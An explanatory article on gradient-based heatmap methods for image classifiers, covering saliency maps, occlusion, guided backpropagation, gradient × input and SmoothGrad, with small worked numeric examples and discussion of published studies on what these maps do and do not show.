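# Saliency maps and Grad-CAM: explaining image classifiers by gradients, from input pixels to hidden units

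## Image classifiers, class scores and the question a heatmap answers

An image classifier takes in a picture and returns a number, called a score, for each of its classes, such as "tennis ball" or "Pomeranian". The usual ImageNet benchmark has a thousand classes. Saliency maps and Grad-CAM are methods of explaining these scores with a heatmap, a grid of importance values laid over the picture for one chosen class. Both compute the heatmap from a gradient, which measures how much an output changes when something earlier in the computation changes slightly. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) introduced the gradient saliency map, which has a value for every pixel. Grad-CAM, which Ramprasaath Selvaraju and colleagues published in 2017, uses the coarser grids of numbers deep inside the network. The same gradient can also give each of these internal numbers,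 called hidden units, its own importance value.

The classifiers discussed here are mostly convolutional networks. In 2012 one of them, AlexNet, had an error rate of 16.4% on ImageNet, compared with 26.1% for the runner-up. Zeiler and Fergus (2013) wrote in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* that nobody clearly understood why such networks did so well. Bau (2024) says in *Salience Maps* that they are hard to understand because the computation is too long to follow and its inputs, single pixels, mean very little on their own. Convolutional networks dominated computer vision until about 2020, when transformers, a different design, began to displace them.

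### From pixels to class scores

A convolutional network slides small filters across an image. At each position, it multiplies the filter's weights by the pixels underneath and adds the products. For example, if a row of four grey pixels has brightness 1, 2, 6 and 5, a filter with weights (−1, +1) gives 2 − 1 = 1, 6 − 2 = 4 and 5 − 6 = −1. This filter measures how much the brightness rises from left to right. A second filter, (+1, −1), measures how much it falls, and gives −1, −4 and 1. Each filter's outputs form a channel, a grid of hidden units that all do the same calculation at different places.

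Next comes the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. The "rise" channel becomes 1, 4, 0 and the "fall" channel 0, 0, 1. Max pooling then shrinks each channel by keeping only the largest value in each neighbourhood. With one neighbourhood covering all three positions, 4 survives from the rise channel and 1 from the fall channel. A fully connected layer, in which every output is a weighted sum of all the inputs, turns these two numbers into class scores. Suppose there are three classes, with these weights:

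- class X: 2 × rise − 3 × fall = 5
- class Y: 1 × rise − 1 × fall = 3
- class Z: 0 × rise + 1 × fall = 1

A real network repeats the filter, ReLU and pooling steps over several layers, and training sets all the weights. Zeiler and Fergus's version takes a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers. Its first layer has 96 filters, each of which is 7 pixels square, covers all three colour channels and moves two pixels at a time (a stride of 2). After pooling, this leaves 96 channels of 55 × 55 units. Five such layers end in 256 channels of only 6 × 6, and these 9,216 numbers go into the fully connected layers. Many later networks, including the ResNet family, replace most of the fully connected part with global average pooling. They average each final channel over all its positions and compute the class scores from these averages, one per channel. Averaging discards the information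 about position that a heatmap has to recover.

The last step is the softmax, which turns class scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_j e^{S_j}}$$

Scores of 5, 3 and 1 for classes X, Y and Z become probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. If the score of class Y falls from 3 to 0 and the others stay the same, the probability of class X rises to 0.976, although its own score has not changed. An optimiser can therefore raise a class's probability just by lowering the other classes' scores, so Simonyan and colleagues used the score $S_c$ instead when they generated images to represent a class. They also tried the probability and got visually weaker images. Gradient heatmaps normally start from the score too.

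### Why deep channels are coarse but respond to more complex content

A unit in the first layer depends on the few pixels under its filter. A unit in the second layer depends on several first-layer units, and through them on a wider patch of the image. This patch is the unit's receptive field. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) derives its width for a network of $L$ layers, where layer $l$ has filter width $k_l$ and stride $s_l$:

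$$r_0 = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i$$

The product of the strides makes the field grow quickly. Three convolutions of width 3 with stride 1 give a field of only 7 pixels. Adding a pooling step of width 2 and stride 2 after each of the first two convolutions widens it to 1 + 2 + 1 + 4 + 2 + 8 = 18 pixels. The spacing between neighbouring deep units, measured in the original image, is the product of all the strides, here 4 pixels. The pooling steps therefore let each unit draw on more of the image but leave fewer units to cover it. In Zeiler and Fergus's network, the final 6 × 6 grid has one cell for about every 37 pixels of width, which is too coarse for a heatmap to show a dog's outline.

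Units in deeper layers respond to more complex patterns. Zeiler and Fergus took a channel's nine strongest responses across a set of test images and projected each one back to pixels to see which pattern had caused it. Layer 2 responded to corners and to combinations of edge and colour, and layer 3 to printed text and textures such as mesh. Layer 4 responded to dog faces and birds' legs, and layer 5 to whole objects in varied poses, such as keyboards. People assign these labels by interpreting the strongest responses, and the labels can easily be wrong. One layer-5 channel responded to image patches that seemed to have nothing in common, but the projections showed that it was responding to the grass behind the objects.

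### The gradient, and how one backward pass yields it everywhere

The gradient of a score with respect to a number is the change in the score per small change in that number, with everything else held fixed. If a pixel goes up by 0.01 and the score goes up by 0.03, the gradient at that pixel is 3. Almost every number in a convolutional network has a gradient because, as Stanford CS231n's *Convolutional Neural Networks* points out, the whole network from raw pixels to class scores is a single differentiable function.

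One could find all the gradients by nudging each pixel in turn and rerunning the network. Backpropagation gets them in one sweep from the score back to the image. At each step it multiplies the gradient that has arrived from above by the local effect of the step (the chain rule of calculus). Simonyan and colleagues write out the rule for each kind of layer:

- A convolution passes the gradient back through the same filter, flipped.
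- A ReLU lets the gradient through where its input was positive and stops it elsewhere.
- Max pooling sends the whole gradient to the unit that had the largest value.

In the four-pixel example, the score of class X is 2 × rise − 3 × fall, so its gradient is 2 at the pooled rise value and −3 at the pooled fall value. Pooling passes each gradient back to the unit with the largest value in its channel, so the 2 goes to the middle rise unit, whose value was 4, and the −3 goes to the last fall unit. Both units had positive inputs, so the ReLU passes both gradients unchanged. The rise unit computed pixel 3 minus pixel 2, so it contributes +2 to the gradient at pixel 3 and −2 at pixel 2. The fall unit computed pixel 3 minus pixel 4, so it contributes −3 at pixel 3 and +3 at pixel 4. The total gradients at pixels 1 to 4 are 0, −2, −1 and +3.

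Backpropagating from a class score to the pixels also gives the gradients at the hidden units, without extra computation. Training uses the same procedure to adjust the weights, but when making a heatmap we keep the weights fixed and use the gradient at the pixels or at a hidden layer. We can check a gradient by changing an input slightly and measuring how much the output changes. Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, a set of lecture notes written largely by an AI model, compares the two methods on a single trained neuron and finds that they agree to about one part in a billion.

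### Occlusion: cover a patch and run the network again

A more direct test of whether part of an image matters is to remove it. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square over the picture, ran the classifier at each position, and mapped the probability of the correct class. For a photograph of a Pomeranian, the probability dropped sharply when the square hid the dog's face. When the square hid the face but left a ball in view, the most probable label became "tennis ball". They concluded that the network was locating objects, not just relying on the surroundings. The published evidence for this is three photographs. Because they measured probability, a drop can mean either that the evidence for the dog was lost or that the evidence for another class got stronger.

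Occlusion is easy to understand but takes a lot of computation. If a grey square 32 pixels wide moves across a 224 × 224 image in steps of 8, it has (224 − 32)/8 + 1 = 25 positions along each side, so one map takes 625 runs of the network. Moving it one pixel at a time takes 193 × 193 = 37,249 runs. A gradient map needs one forward pass and one backward pass, and the backward pass takes about as much computation as one or two forward passes. This comparison slightly understates occlusion's efficiency, since its 625 runs serve all thousand classes at once, while the gradient needs a new backward pass for each class. The gap widens again for hidden units, because switching off the 9,216 units of the final grid one at a time would take 9,216 partial reruns, while the same single backward pass covers them all.

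The choice of cover is also arbitrary. Bau asks why it should be a square rather than a circle, or a blur rather than a grey patch. Covering one thing at a time can miss whatever the image contains twice. If a photograph shows two dogs and either alone is enough for a high class score, hiding one barely changes the score, and the map may be blank over both.

The gradient is cheap because it answers a narrower question. It describes tiny changes, and greying out a pixel is a large one. In the four-pixel example, let grey be a brightness of 3 and cover each pixel in turn:

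| Pixel | Brightness | Gradient of class X's score | Change the gradient predicts | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| 3 | 6 | −1 | +3 | −1 |
| 4 | 5 | +3 | −6 | −6 |

They differ at pixel 3. Dimming it slightly raises the score, as the gradient predicts, up to 6 when its brightness reaches 5. With further dimming, there is no longer a fall from pixel 3 to pixel 4, but the rise from pixel 2 to pixel 3 keeps shrinking, so the score eventually drops below where it started. The gradient therefore gives the wrong direction for the large change.

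### Three questions that one heatmap may seem to answer

A bright patch on a dog's face can be read in at least three ways: the dog is there, the score would change if the patch changed, or the patch gave the picture its high score. These are claims about location, sensitivity and contribution, and they are easy to confuse. Simonyan and colleagues move from sensitivity to location within two sentences, writing that a large gradient marks the pixels that need to change least to affect the score most, and that one can expect such pixels to correspond to the object's location. The sensitivity claim follows from the definition of a gradient, but the location claim is a guess about photographs and trained networks. The guess is often a good one, but it needs testing.

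It fails when a network has learned to use something other than the object. Birchfield painted a small white square into the top-left corner of every car picture in a training set of cats and cars. The network classified 98% of test images correctly when the square was present and 63% when it was absent. The gradient saliency map peaked inside that corner on 96% of the marked images, and Grad-CAM's heatmap did so on 100%. These maps are useless for locating the car, but they seem to show correctly what the score depends on. Because the network was tiny and its flaw was planted, the experiment illustrates that the two can differ but is little evidence of how often they do in practice.

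Even in a simple function, a pixel can contribute to a score that is not sensitive to small changes in that pixel. Suppose a score is the sum of two pixels, capped at 1, and both pixels equal 1. The sum is 2, so a small change to either pixel leaves the score at 1, and both gradients are zero. Yet the pixels raised the score to 1, since it would be 0 if both were 0. *Saliency Maps*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning, describes this problem, known as saturation, and separates heatmap methods that measure sensitivity from those that measure contribution. The first group reports whether changing a pixel would change the prediction. The second divides among the pixels the difference between the prediction for this image and the prediction for a reference image, or baseline.

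A pixel's contribution therefore always depends on the baseline it is compared with. In the four-pixel example, an all-grey row scores 0 for class X, so there are 5 points to divide among the pixels. The drops from covering single pixels add up to 9, so they cannot be the shares. In this simple network, multiplying each gradient by the pixel's difference from grey divides the 5 points exactly: 0, +2, −3 and +6. An all-black row also scores 0, but measuring the differences from black gives 0, −4, −6 and +15. With the same network and image, pixel 2 counts for class X when the baseline is grey and against it when the baseline is black.

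Hidden units raise the same difficulty. In Zeiler and Fergus's picture of a car, the strongest channel in layer 5 responded to the lettering, while the classifier's output was most sensitive to the wheel. In another picture, the strongest channel responded to people's faces, while the output depended on the dog. A strongly active unit therefore need not be one the class score depends on. Bau remarks that the channels' responses look unrelated to the output's sensitivity, which is a bit too strong, since both picked out the face in the picture of a Pomeranian.

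An ordinary photograph usually comes with no independent record of what the network used to classify it, so a strange heatmap is hard to interpret. Molnar ran several methods on a picture of a dog beside a copy of his book, which a standard network labelled "greyhound" with a probability of 35%. The gradient map highlighted the dog and some areas around the book, while Grad-CAM highlighted only the area of the book. Grad-CAM may have failed on this image, or something about the book may have raised the greyhound score, and the heatmap alone is not enough to tell which.

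## The gradient of the class score as a saliency map

Simonyan and colleagues wanted to rank the pixels of one image by their influence on one class score. They started from a linear classifier, where the ranking is easy to find. It multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

$$S_c(I) = w_c^T I + b_c$$

Here $I$ is the image as a list of pixel values, $w_c$ holds a weight for each pixel, and $b_c$ is a constant. If a pixel has a weight of 5, brightening it by 0.1 raises the score by 0.5, whatever the other pixels are. If the weight is −5, the same change lowers the score by 0.5. The absolute values of the weights therefore rank the pixels by how strongly they affect the score.

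A deep network has no fixed weight for each pixel, because the effect of one pixel depends on the others. Close to a particular image $I_0$, however, its class score behaves almost like a linear function. The first-order Taylor expansion gives that function:

$$S_c(I) \approx S_c(I_0) + w^T (I - I_0), \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

The weights $w$ are the gradient of the class score at $I_0$. Simonyan and colleagues use them like the weights of a linear classifier, except that each image has its own set.

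For a network made of convolutions, ReLUs, max pooling and fully connected layers, the formula is exact in a small region around almost any image. It stops being exact when a ReLU switches on or off or when a different unit has the largest value in a pooling window. The Taylor argument doesn't give the size of this region, which can be tiny in a large network. In the four-pixel example, the gradient for class X is (0, −2, −1, +3). If pixel 2 goes from 2 to 2.5, the formula gives a score of 5 − 2 × 0.5 = 4, which is exactly the network's output.

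### Computing the map

The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the image through the network and choose a class, usually the one with the highest score.
2. Backpropagate the score of this class to the pixels. A colour image gets three gradients per pixel, one each for red, green and blue.
3. Take the absolute value of every gradient.
4. Give each pixel the largest of its three values.

The value of the map at row $i$ and column $j$ is $M_{ij} = \max_k |w_{ijk}|$, where $k$ runs over the colours. A pixel with gradients of 0.2, −0.9 and 0.4 gets a value of 0.9. Simonyan and colleagues give no reason for preferring the maximum to the average of the absolute values, which would be 0.5.

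Their network resembled AlexNet and was trained on 1.2 million images labelled with a class but not with the locations of objects. It classified a photograph by averaging its predictions over ten cropped and mirrored versions, so they also made a map for each version and averaged the ten. This probably makes their published maps a little smoother than a map from a single gradient.

Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, noticed that a few pixels have much larger gradients than the rest, which can make the displayed map almost entirely black, so they capped the values at the 99th percentile. They call the result a sensitivity map, while Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, class the method among "vanilla gradients".

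Simonyan and colleagues acknowledged that a similar technique already existed. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009; journal publication 2010) had explained classifications with the gradient of the class probability. It kept the gradient's signs, so each component showed whether increasing the corresponding feature would raise or lower the probability.

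They tried this on a classifier that predicts whether a chemical causes mutations from counts of 142 molecular substructures. They ranked the substructures by their average gradient over 4,512 test compounds. Nine of the ten substructures known to cause mutations ranked near the top, and the five known to counteract them had an average rank of 138. The gradients also showed that epoxides, one of the harmful substructures, raised the predicted risk for most compounds but not for steroids, an exception chemists already knew about. This is better evidence than a plausible-looking heatmap because the results could be checked against known chemistry.

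### What the absolute value hides

Consider a network with two grey pixels, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and two hidden units:

$$S = 3\max(0,\; x_1 - x_2) + \max(0,\; x_2 - 0.5)$$

Let $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0.2$. The first unit has input 0.8 and outputs it unchanged. The second has input −0.3 and outputs zero, so the score is 3 × 0.8 = 2.4. In the backward pass, the first unit contributes +3 to the gradient at $x_1$ and −3 at $x_2$, and the second contributes nothing. The gradient is (3, −3) and the saliency map is (3, 3).

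The two pixels look the same in the map, but raising $x_1$ by 0.1 increases the score to 2.7, while raising $x_2$ by 0.1 reduces it to 2.1.

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, left saliency maps out of their comparison because the absolute value of the gradient doesn't distinguish positive from negative evidence. Samek, Wiegand and Müller (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, show the same problem with text. Their classifier correctly assigned a message to a newsgroup about medicine, although the message contained words such as "astronaut" and "Shuttle". The absolute gradient did not separate the words that supported "medicine" from those that pointed to "space".

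Smilkov and colleagues nevertheless found that dropping the sign gave clearer pictures for the photographs in ImageNet, and they suggest that this is because the sign depends on context. Brightening a ball that is darker than its background may make it harder to recognise, so its pixels have negative gradients, while the pixels of a ball lighter than its background have positive ones. The ball matters in both cases. The sign is more useful for handwritten digits that are always white on black, since a positive gradient consistently means that brightening the pixel would raise the class score. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) also found that gradient methods consistently depended on taking absolute values.

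A negative gradient means that brightening the pixel would lower the class score. It is not necessarily evidence against the class, because the pixel's darkness may be part of what makes the score high, as with the dark ball.

### Why the score and not the probability

Simonyan and colleagues explained their choice of the score when they described another method, which creates an image to represent a class. It starts from an image of zeros and repeatedly adjusts the pixels by gradient steps to maximise

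$$S_c(I) - \lambda \lVert I \rVert_2^2$$

The network's weights stay fixed, and the term with $\lambda$ discourages extreme pixel values. The average training image is added at the end. Each resulting image combines different aspects of a class's appearance. It illustrates what raises the class score in general, while a saliency map describes the score of one particular photograph.

Their worry about an optimiser suppressing the other classes has less force for a saliency map, which optimises nothing, but the other classes do affect the probability's gradient. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, derive the relationship. For any pixel $x$, it can be written as

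$$\frac{\partial P_c}{\partial x} = P_c\left(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x} - \sum_j P_j \frac{\partial S_j}{\partial x}\right)$$

The sum is the average of all the classes' gradients, weighted by their probabilities. A pixel that raises every score equally therefore has no effect on the probability. In the four-pixel example, where the probabilities of X, Y and Z are 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, the gradients are:

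| Pixel | Score of X | Score of Y | Score of Z | Probability of X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −2 | −1 | 0 | −0.13 |
| 3 | −1 | 0 | +1 | −0.13 |
| 4 | +3 | +1 | −1 | +0.26 |

Pixel 2 affects the score of X twice as much as pixel 3 does, but they affect its probability equally. Brightening either pixel lowers the score of X. Brightening pixel 2 also lowers the score of Y, which partly offsets the drop in X's probability, while brightening pixel 3 raises the score of Z, which adds to the drop. The score is therefore suited to finding what affects X alone, and the probability to finding what affects X relative to the other classes. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) derives the same kind of subtraction for Grad-CAM's heatmaps and describes the choice between score and probability as still debated.

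Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, raise a more serious objection to using the score. Adding the same function of the image to every class score doesn't change any probability, but it can change the saliency map. For example, adding 10 times the brightness of pixel 1 to all three scores changes the map for X from (0, 2, 1, 3) to (10, 2, 1, 3). Pixel 1 is now the most important pixel in the map, although it still has no effect on any probability. Two networks can make identical predictions for every image and have completely different saliency maps.

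This makes it puzzling that the maps of ordinary networks so often highlight the object. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that training also has an unintended effect, which is that the scores come to carry some information about how typical an image is of its class. To test this, they added an objective that strengthened this property when training a network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The gradient maps became more structured and explanatory, although accuracy fell from 78.0% to 72.2%. Weakening the property made the maps less structured and explanatory. The experiment supports their explanation, but they only conjecture that ordinary training produces the property by itself.

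The probability has a different drawback, which is that its gradient shrinks towards zero when the network is nearly certain. Lerma and Lucas generally prefer the probability but accept that methods vulnerable to this problem, such as Grad-CAM, may work better with the score. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark* found that neither was consistently better overall for simple gradient methods, although the score gave better localisation.

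### From a saliency map to a bounding box

To show that the maps contain information about location, Simonyan and colleagues entered them in the localisation task of the 2013 ImageNet competition (ILSVRC-2013). Entrants had five guesses per image to name the object and draw a box around it.

One could put the box around the brightest pixels of the map, but these might cover only the most distinctive part of the object. If a dog's face has the strongest effect on the score, for example, the box would miss its body. Simonyan and colleagues therefore used colour to extend the highlighted area:

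1. They took the pixels above the 95% quantile of the map, the top 5%, as samples of the object's colours.
2. They took those below the 30% quantile as samples of the background's colours.
3. They fitted a colour model to each set of samples. GraphCut, an existing segmentation algorithm, then used the two models to divide the whole image into object and background.
4. They kept the largest connected piece of the object and drew a box around it.

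They repeated this for each of the five highest-scoring classes. Their error was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which was trained on labelled boxes. Their entry from the previous year, also trained on labelled boxes, had an error of 50.0% on the same dataset.

The result shows that a network trained without boxes can yield useful ones, but it is hard to tell how much the maps contributed. The 2012 entry used an older kind of image recognition, so better classification may account for some of the improvement. Colour segmentation also helped produce the boxes, and the paper doesn't report the error rate without it or the error rate of a simple box in the middle of the image. Selvaraju and colleagues later compared saliency maps with Grad-CAM on a single network, VGG-16.

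### Sensitivity is not contribution

The linear classifier that motivated the map allows two rankings of pixels. Simonyan and colleagues rank a pixel by its weight, but one could instead rank it by its weight times its value, which is the amount it adds to the score. The two rankings can differ because a pixel with a large weight adds nothing if its value is zero.

Ancona and colleagues explain the difference with an example of two investments. Suppose someone's capital in ten years will be 1.05 times the first investment plus 10 times the second. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar should go into the second. But if the person has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first contributes $105,000 and the second only $10,000, so the gradients are the wrong guide to where the final capital came from.

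In the two-pixel example, a black image has a score of zero. Relative to black, $x_1$ contributes 3 × 1 = 3 and $x_2$ contributes −3 × 0.2 = −0.6, which add up to the score of 2.4. But the map gives both pixels a value of 3. Multiplying the gradient by the input gives the exact contributions here because the same hidden unit stays on all the way from black to the image. This is rarely true in a deep network.

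Samek and colleagues make the same point about a photograph of a rooster partly hidden by yellow flowers. They argue that the gradient would highlight the flowers, because changing those pixels could reveal more of the rooster and raise its score, even though the flowers are not evidence of a rooster. Similarly, Baehrens and colleagues found that the gradient for a handwritten "two" marked blank areas where extra strokes would turn it into an "eight". This helps someone who wants to change the classification, but it could mislead someone looking for the strokes that made the digit a "two".

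The capped sum of two pixels had zero gradients because the score had gone flat, but a decisive feature can also have a zero gradient at a peak. Baehrens and colleagues give an example with three clusters of points in a horizontal row, where the middle cluster belongs to a different class from the outer two. At the centre of the middle cluster, the probability of its class is at a maximum, so the gradient is zero, although horizontal position entirely determines the class. They suggest using second derivatives in such cases, which would show that horizontal position matters but would not favour left or right. Second derivatives do not help if the output is completely flat around the point, as in the saturation problem that *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) discusses.

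### Why raw maps look noisy

A typical saliency map is brighter on the object but also speckled with isolated bright pixels, many of them in the background. For a picture of a volcano, Samek and colleagues found large values in plain sky. Smilkov and colleagues proposed that much of this speckling comes from gradients that change abruptly between almost identical images. They gradually added a very small amount of random noise to an image, too little for a person to see or for the network to misclassify the image, and the gradients at one pixel changed strongly. They plotted this for only one pixel of one image, but the way these networks work gives good reason to expect the same for other pixels and images.

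The four-pixel example shows how this can happen. Max pooling keeps the largest rise in brightness between neighbouring pixels. If pixel 2 has a brightness of 3.49, the largest rise is from pixel 2 to pixel 3, and the map for class X is (0, 2, 1, 3). If its brightness is 3.51, the largest rise is from pixel 1 to pixel 2, and the map is (2, 2, 3, 3). The gradient at pixel 2 also flips from −2 to +2, yet the score is 2.02 in both cases. A real network has many pooling steps and ReLUs where such a switch can occur.

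Abrupt changes may not fully explain the noise. In *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) criticized researchers for building methods on this and other hypotheses without testing them rigorously. Smilkov and colleagues had acknowledged that the scattered pixels might actually be important to the network. To test this, Kim and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, after covering the upper left corner of every training image with a 10 × 10 patch of random pixels. The patch contained no information about the class, but the trained network's saliency maps were still nonzero there.

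The experiment shows that a network can remain sensitive to pixels that are useless for its task. This fits their explanation that networks fail to filter out irrelevant features. If an irrelevant feature makes a ReLU's input positive, the ReLU passes it forward and later lets the gradient back through. But it does not quite follow that saliency maps can be "untruthful", as they concluded. A nonzero gradient means that changing the patch slightly would change the score, and that is true of this network.

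Kim and colleagues found some further support for this inside the network. In 100 correctly classified images, switching off hidden units on the object reduced the correct class's lead more than switching off units in the background. The background units seemed to be active about as often as those on the object, though Kim and colleagues judged this only by eye. They also saw small background gradients in the deep layers grow as backpropagation multiplied them on the way to the pixels.

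These explanations are compatible, and the evidence does not show how much of the noise each accounts for. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still describes it as uncertain whether the noise reflects real features of the model or limitations of the method.

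## Changing or averaging the pixel gradient

Researchers have tried to improve on the raw gradient in several ways. Deconvolution and guided backpropagation change the backward pass, and SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many noisy copies of an image. All three tend to give cleaner pictures. Gradient × input and integrated gradients are instead meant to estimate how much each pixel contributed to the score.

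### Stopping negative signals at the ReLUs

Zeiler and Fergus used deconvolution to make their pictures of the patterns that channels respond to. They picked one active hidden unit, set the other activations in its layer to zero, and ran the network's steps in reverse, back to the pixels. To reverse max pooling, they put each value back where the forward pass had found the largest value. To reverse a convolution, they applied the same filter, flipped. At each ReLU, they set negative numbers in the backward signal to zero. A ReLU's outputs are never negative, so they wanted the reconstructed activations to be non-negative too.

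Simonyan and colleagues compared the methods layer by layer and proved that this is almost the same as backpropagation. The steps for convolutions and max pooling are identical, so the two methods differ only at a ReLU. Let $R_{n+1}$ be the signal that reaches the ReLU from above, $R_n$ the signal that it passes down, and $X_n$ its input in the forward pass:

$$\text{gradient: } R_n = R_{n+1}\,\mathbf{1}(X_n > 0) \qquad \text{deconvolution: } R_n = R_{n+1}\,\mathbf{1}(R_{n+1} > 0)$$

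The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The gradient computation sets the backward signal to zero at units that were off in the forward pass, while deconvolution sets it to zero wherever it is negative.

Guided backpropagation, which Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, introduced, applies both conditions. Here are the three rules for three units:

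| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input in the forward pass | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| Signal arriving from above | −1 | 4 | 5 |
| Gradient | −1 | 0 | 5 |
| Deconvolution | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Springenberg and colleagues needed a new method because their network had no max pooling, so deconvolution had no recorded positions to use. Guided backpropagation produced sharp, recognisable structure for the network's higher layers, where deconvolution did not. They blocked negative signals because these come from units that reduce the activation they were visualising. They acknowledged that neither method computes a true gradient.

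Blocking these signals can change the heatmap a great deal. In the four-pixel example, the score of class X is 2 × rise − 3 × fall, and its gradient is (0, −2, −1, +3). Both modified methods block the −3 at the fall unit and give (0, −2, +2, 0). Pixel 4, which has the largest gradient, drops to zero, and pixel 3 changes sign. For class Y, whose score is rise − fall, they give (0, −1, +1, 0). After rescaling for display, X and Y have identical heatmaps, although their true gradients differ.

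Something similar happens in real networks. In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) used a trained VGG-16 network to make maps of a tabby cat photograph for several randomly chosen classes. The saliency map changed greatly from class to class, while the maps from deconvolution and guided backpropagation stayed almost the same. Smilkov and colleagues also found that guided backpropagation seemed the worst of the methods they compared at separating two objects in one image.

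Nie and colleagues explain this with a theorem about a network with one convolutional layer and random weights. If the layer has enough filters, guided backpropagation approximately reproduces the input image, whichever class one chooses. For each patch of the image, guided backpropagation adds up the filters that responded positively to the patch and have a positive weight for the class. A random filter responds positively only if it resembles the patch at least slightly. When many such filters are added, the resemblances accumulate and the random differences cancel, which leaves a copy of the patch. The choice of class determines which filters have positive weights, but any large random selection gives about the same sum. The true gradient also includes filters with negative weights, so the copies of the patch cancel too and only noise remains.

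For filters 3 pixels square with three colours, around a thousand filters are enough for a good copy. The theorem also covers deconvolution when the network has max pooling, because pooling mostly selects units that were on. It doesn't apply directly to trained networks, whose weights are not random, so the evidence for those comes mainly from experiments such as the one with the cat. Nie and colleagues overstate slightly when they call the two methods unrelated in principle to the network's decisions, since in the four-pixel example the map for class Z, (0, 0, +1, −1), differs from the map for X. But a sharp picture from guided backpropagation is weak evidence about what the class score depends on, because even an untrained network can produce one. Researchers now often randomise a network's weights to test other heatmap methods as well.

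### Multiplying the gradient by the input

Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, found that multiplying each gradient by the value of its pixel substantially improved saliency maps. The product estimates how much the score would fall if the pixel were zero, assuming the gradient stays the same as the pixel changes. In the two-pixel example, the products are 3 and −0.6, which add up to the score of 2.4.

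*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) proves that the sum always equals the score in a ReLU network without biases, which are constants that a layer adds to its weighted sums. Biases can break this equality. The second hidden unit in the two-pixel example computes max(0, $x_2$ − 0.5). Its bias of −0.5 had no effect earlier because the unit was off. If $x_2$ rises to 0.8, the unit switches on, the score becomes 3 × 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.9, and the gradient becomes (3, −2). Gradient × input now gives 3 and −1.6, which add up to 1.4. This is 0.5 more than the score because it leaves out the bias of −0.5. *Full-Gradient Representation* therefore proposes giving the biases their own shares of the score.

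Shrikumar and colleagues also showed that gradient × input is equivalent to an earlier method, layer-wise relevance propagation, if the network is made of piecewise linear steps such as ReLUs and the calculation includes the biases. That method divides the class score among the units of the layer below in proportion to what each one added, then repeats the division down to the pixels.

Multiplying by the input makes maps sharper, but Smilkov and colleagues point out that some of the sharpness may come from the photograph. An edge between black and white can appear in the product even if the gradients have no edge there. Pixels with a value of zero can never appear. If zero means black, a map for a black ball on a white background will leave out the ball, even if the network recognises it correctly. Many networks receive images with the average already subtracted, so zero means average brightness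 and mid-grey pixels vanish instead.

Gradient × input also fails when the gradient is zero. Shrikumar and colleagues trained a network to recognise DNA sequences that contained both of two short patterns, GATA and CAGATG. In the example they show, gradient × input missed GATA, while their own method, DeepLIFT, found both patterns. DeepLIFT compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input, so it can detect that a unit has switched off even though no gradient passes through it.

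### SmoothGrad: averaging over noisy copies

To even out the abrupt gradient changes that they blamed for speckle, Smilkov and colleagues added random noise to the image many times, computed the gradient for each copy, and averaged the results:

$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} M_c(x + \varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

Here $M_c$ is the ordinary gradient of the score of class $c$, and each $\varepsilon_k$ is a fresh set of random numbers, one for each pixel value, with standard deviation $\sigma$. The best maps usually came from a $\sigma$ of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values. On a brightness scale from 0 to 255, 20% is 51, enough to make a photograph visibly grainy. The maps barely changed beyond 50 copies, and SmoothGrad with 50 copies takes about 50 times as much computation as a single gradient.

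In the four-pixel example, averaging removes an abrupt change in the gradient. As the brightness of pixel 2 goes from 3.49 to 3.51, the gradient for class X jumps from (0, −2, −1, +3) to (−2, +2, −3, +3). With noise of 0.2, about half of the copies of either image fall on each side of the switch, so the average gradient is about (−1, 0, −2, +3) for both.

Pixel 2 now has a value of about zero because its positive and negative gradients cancel. Yet at a brightness of 3.5, changing pixel 2 in either direction would raise the score. SmoothGrad keeps gradients that are consistent across nearby images and suppresses those that change sign, even where the pixel has a strong effect. It also can't remove an irrelevant background patch from the map if the network always responds to that patch in the same way.

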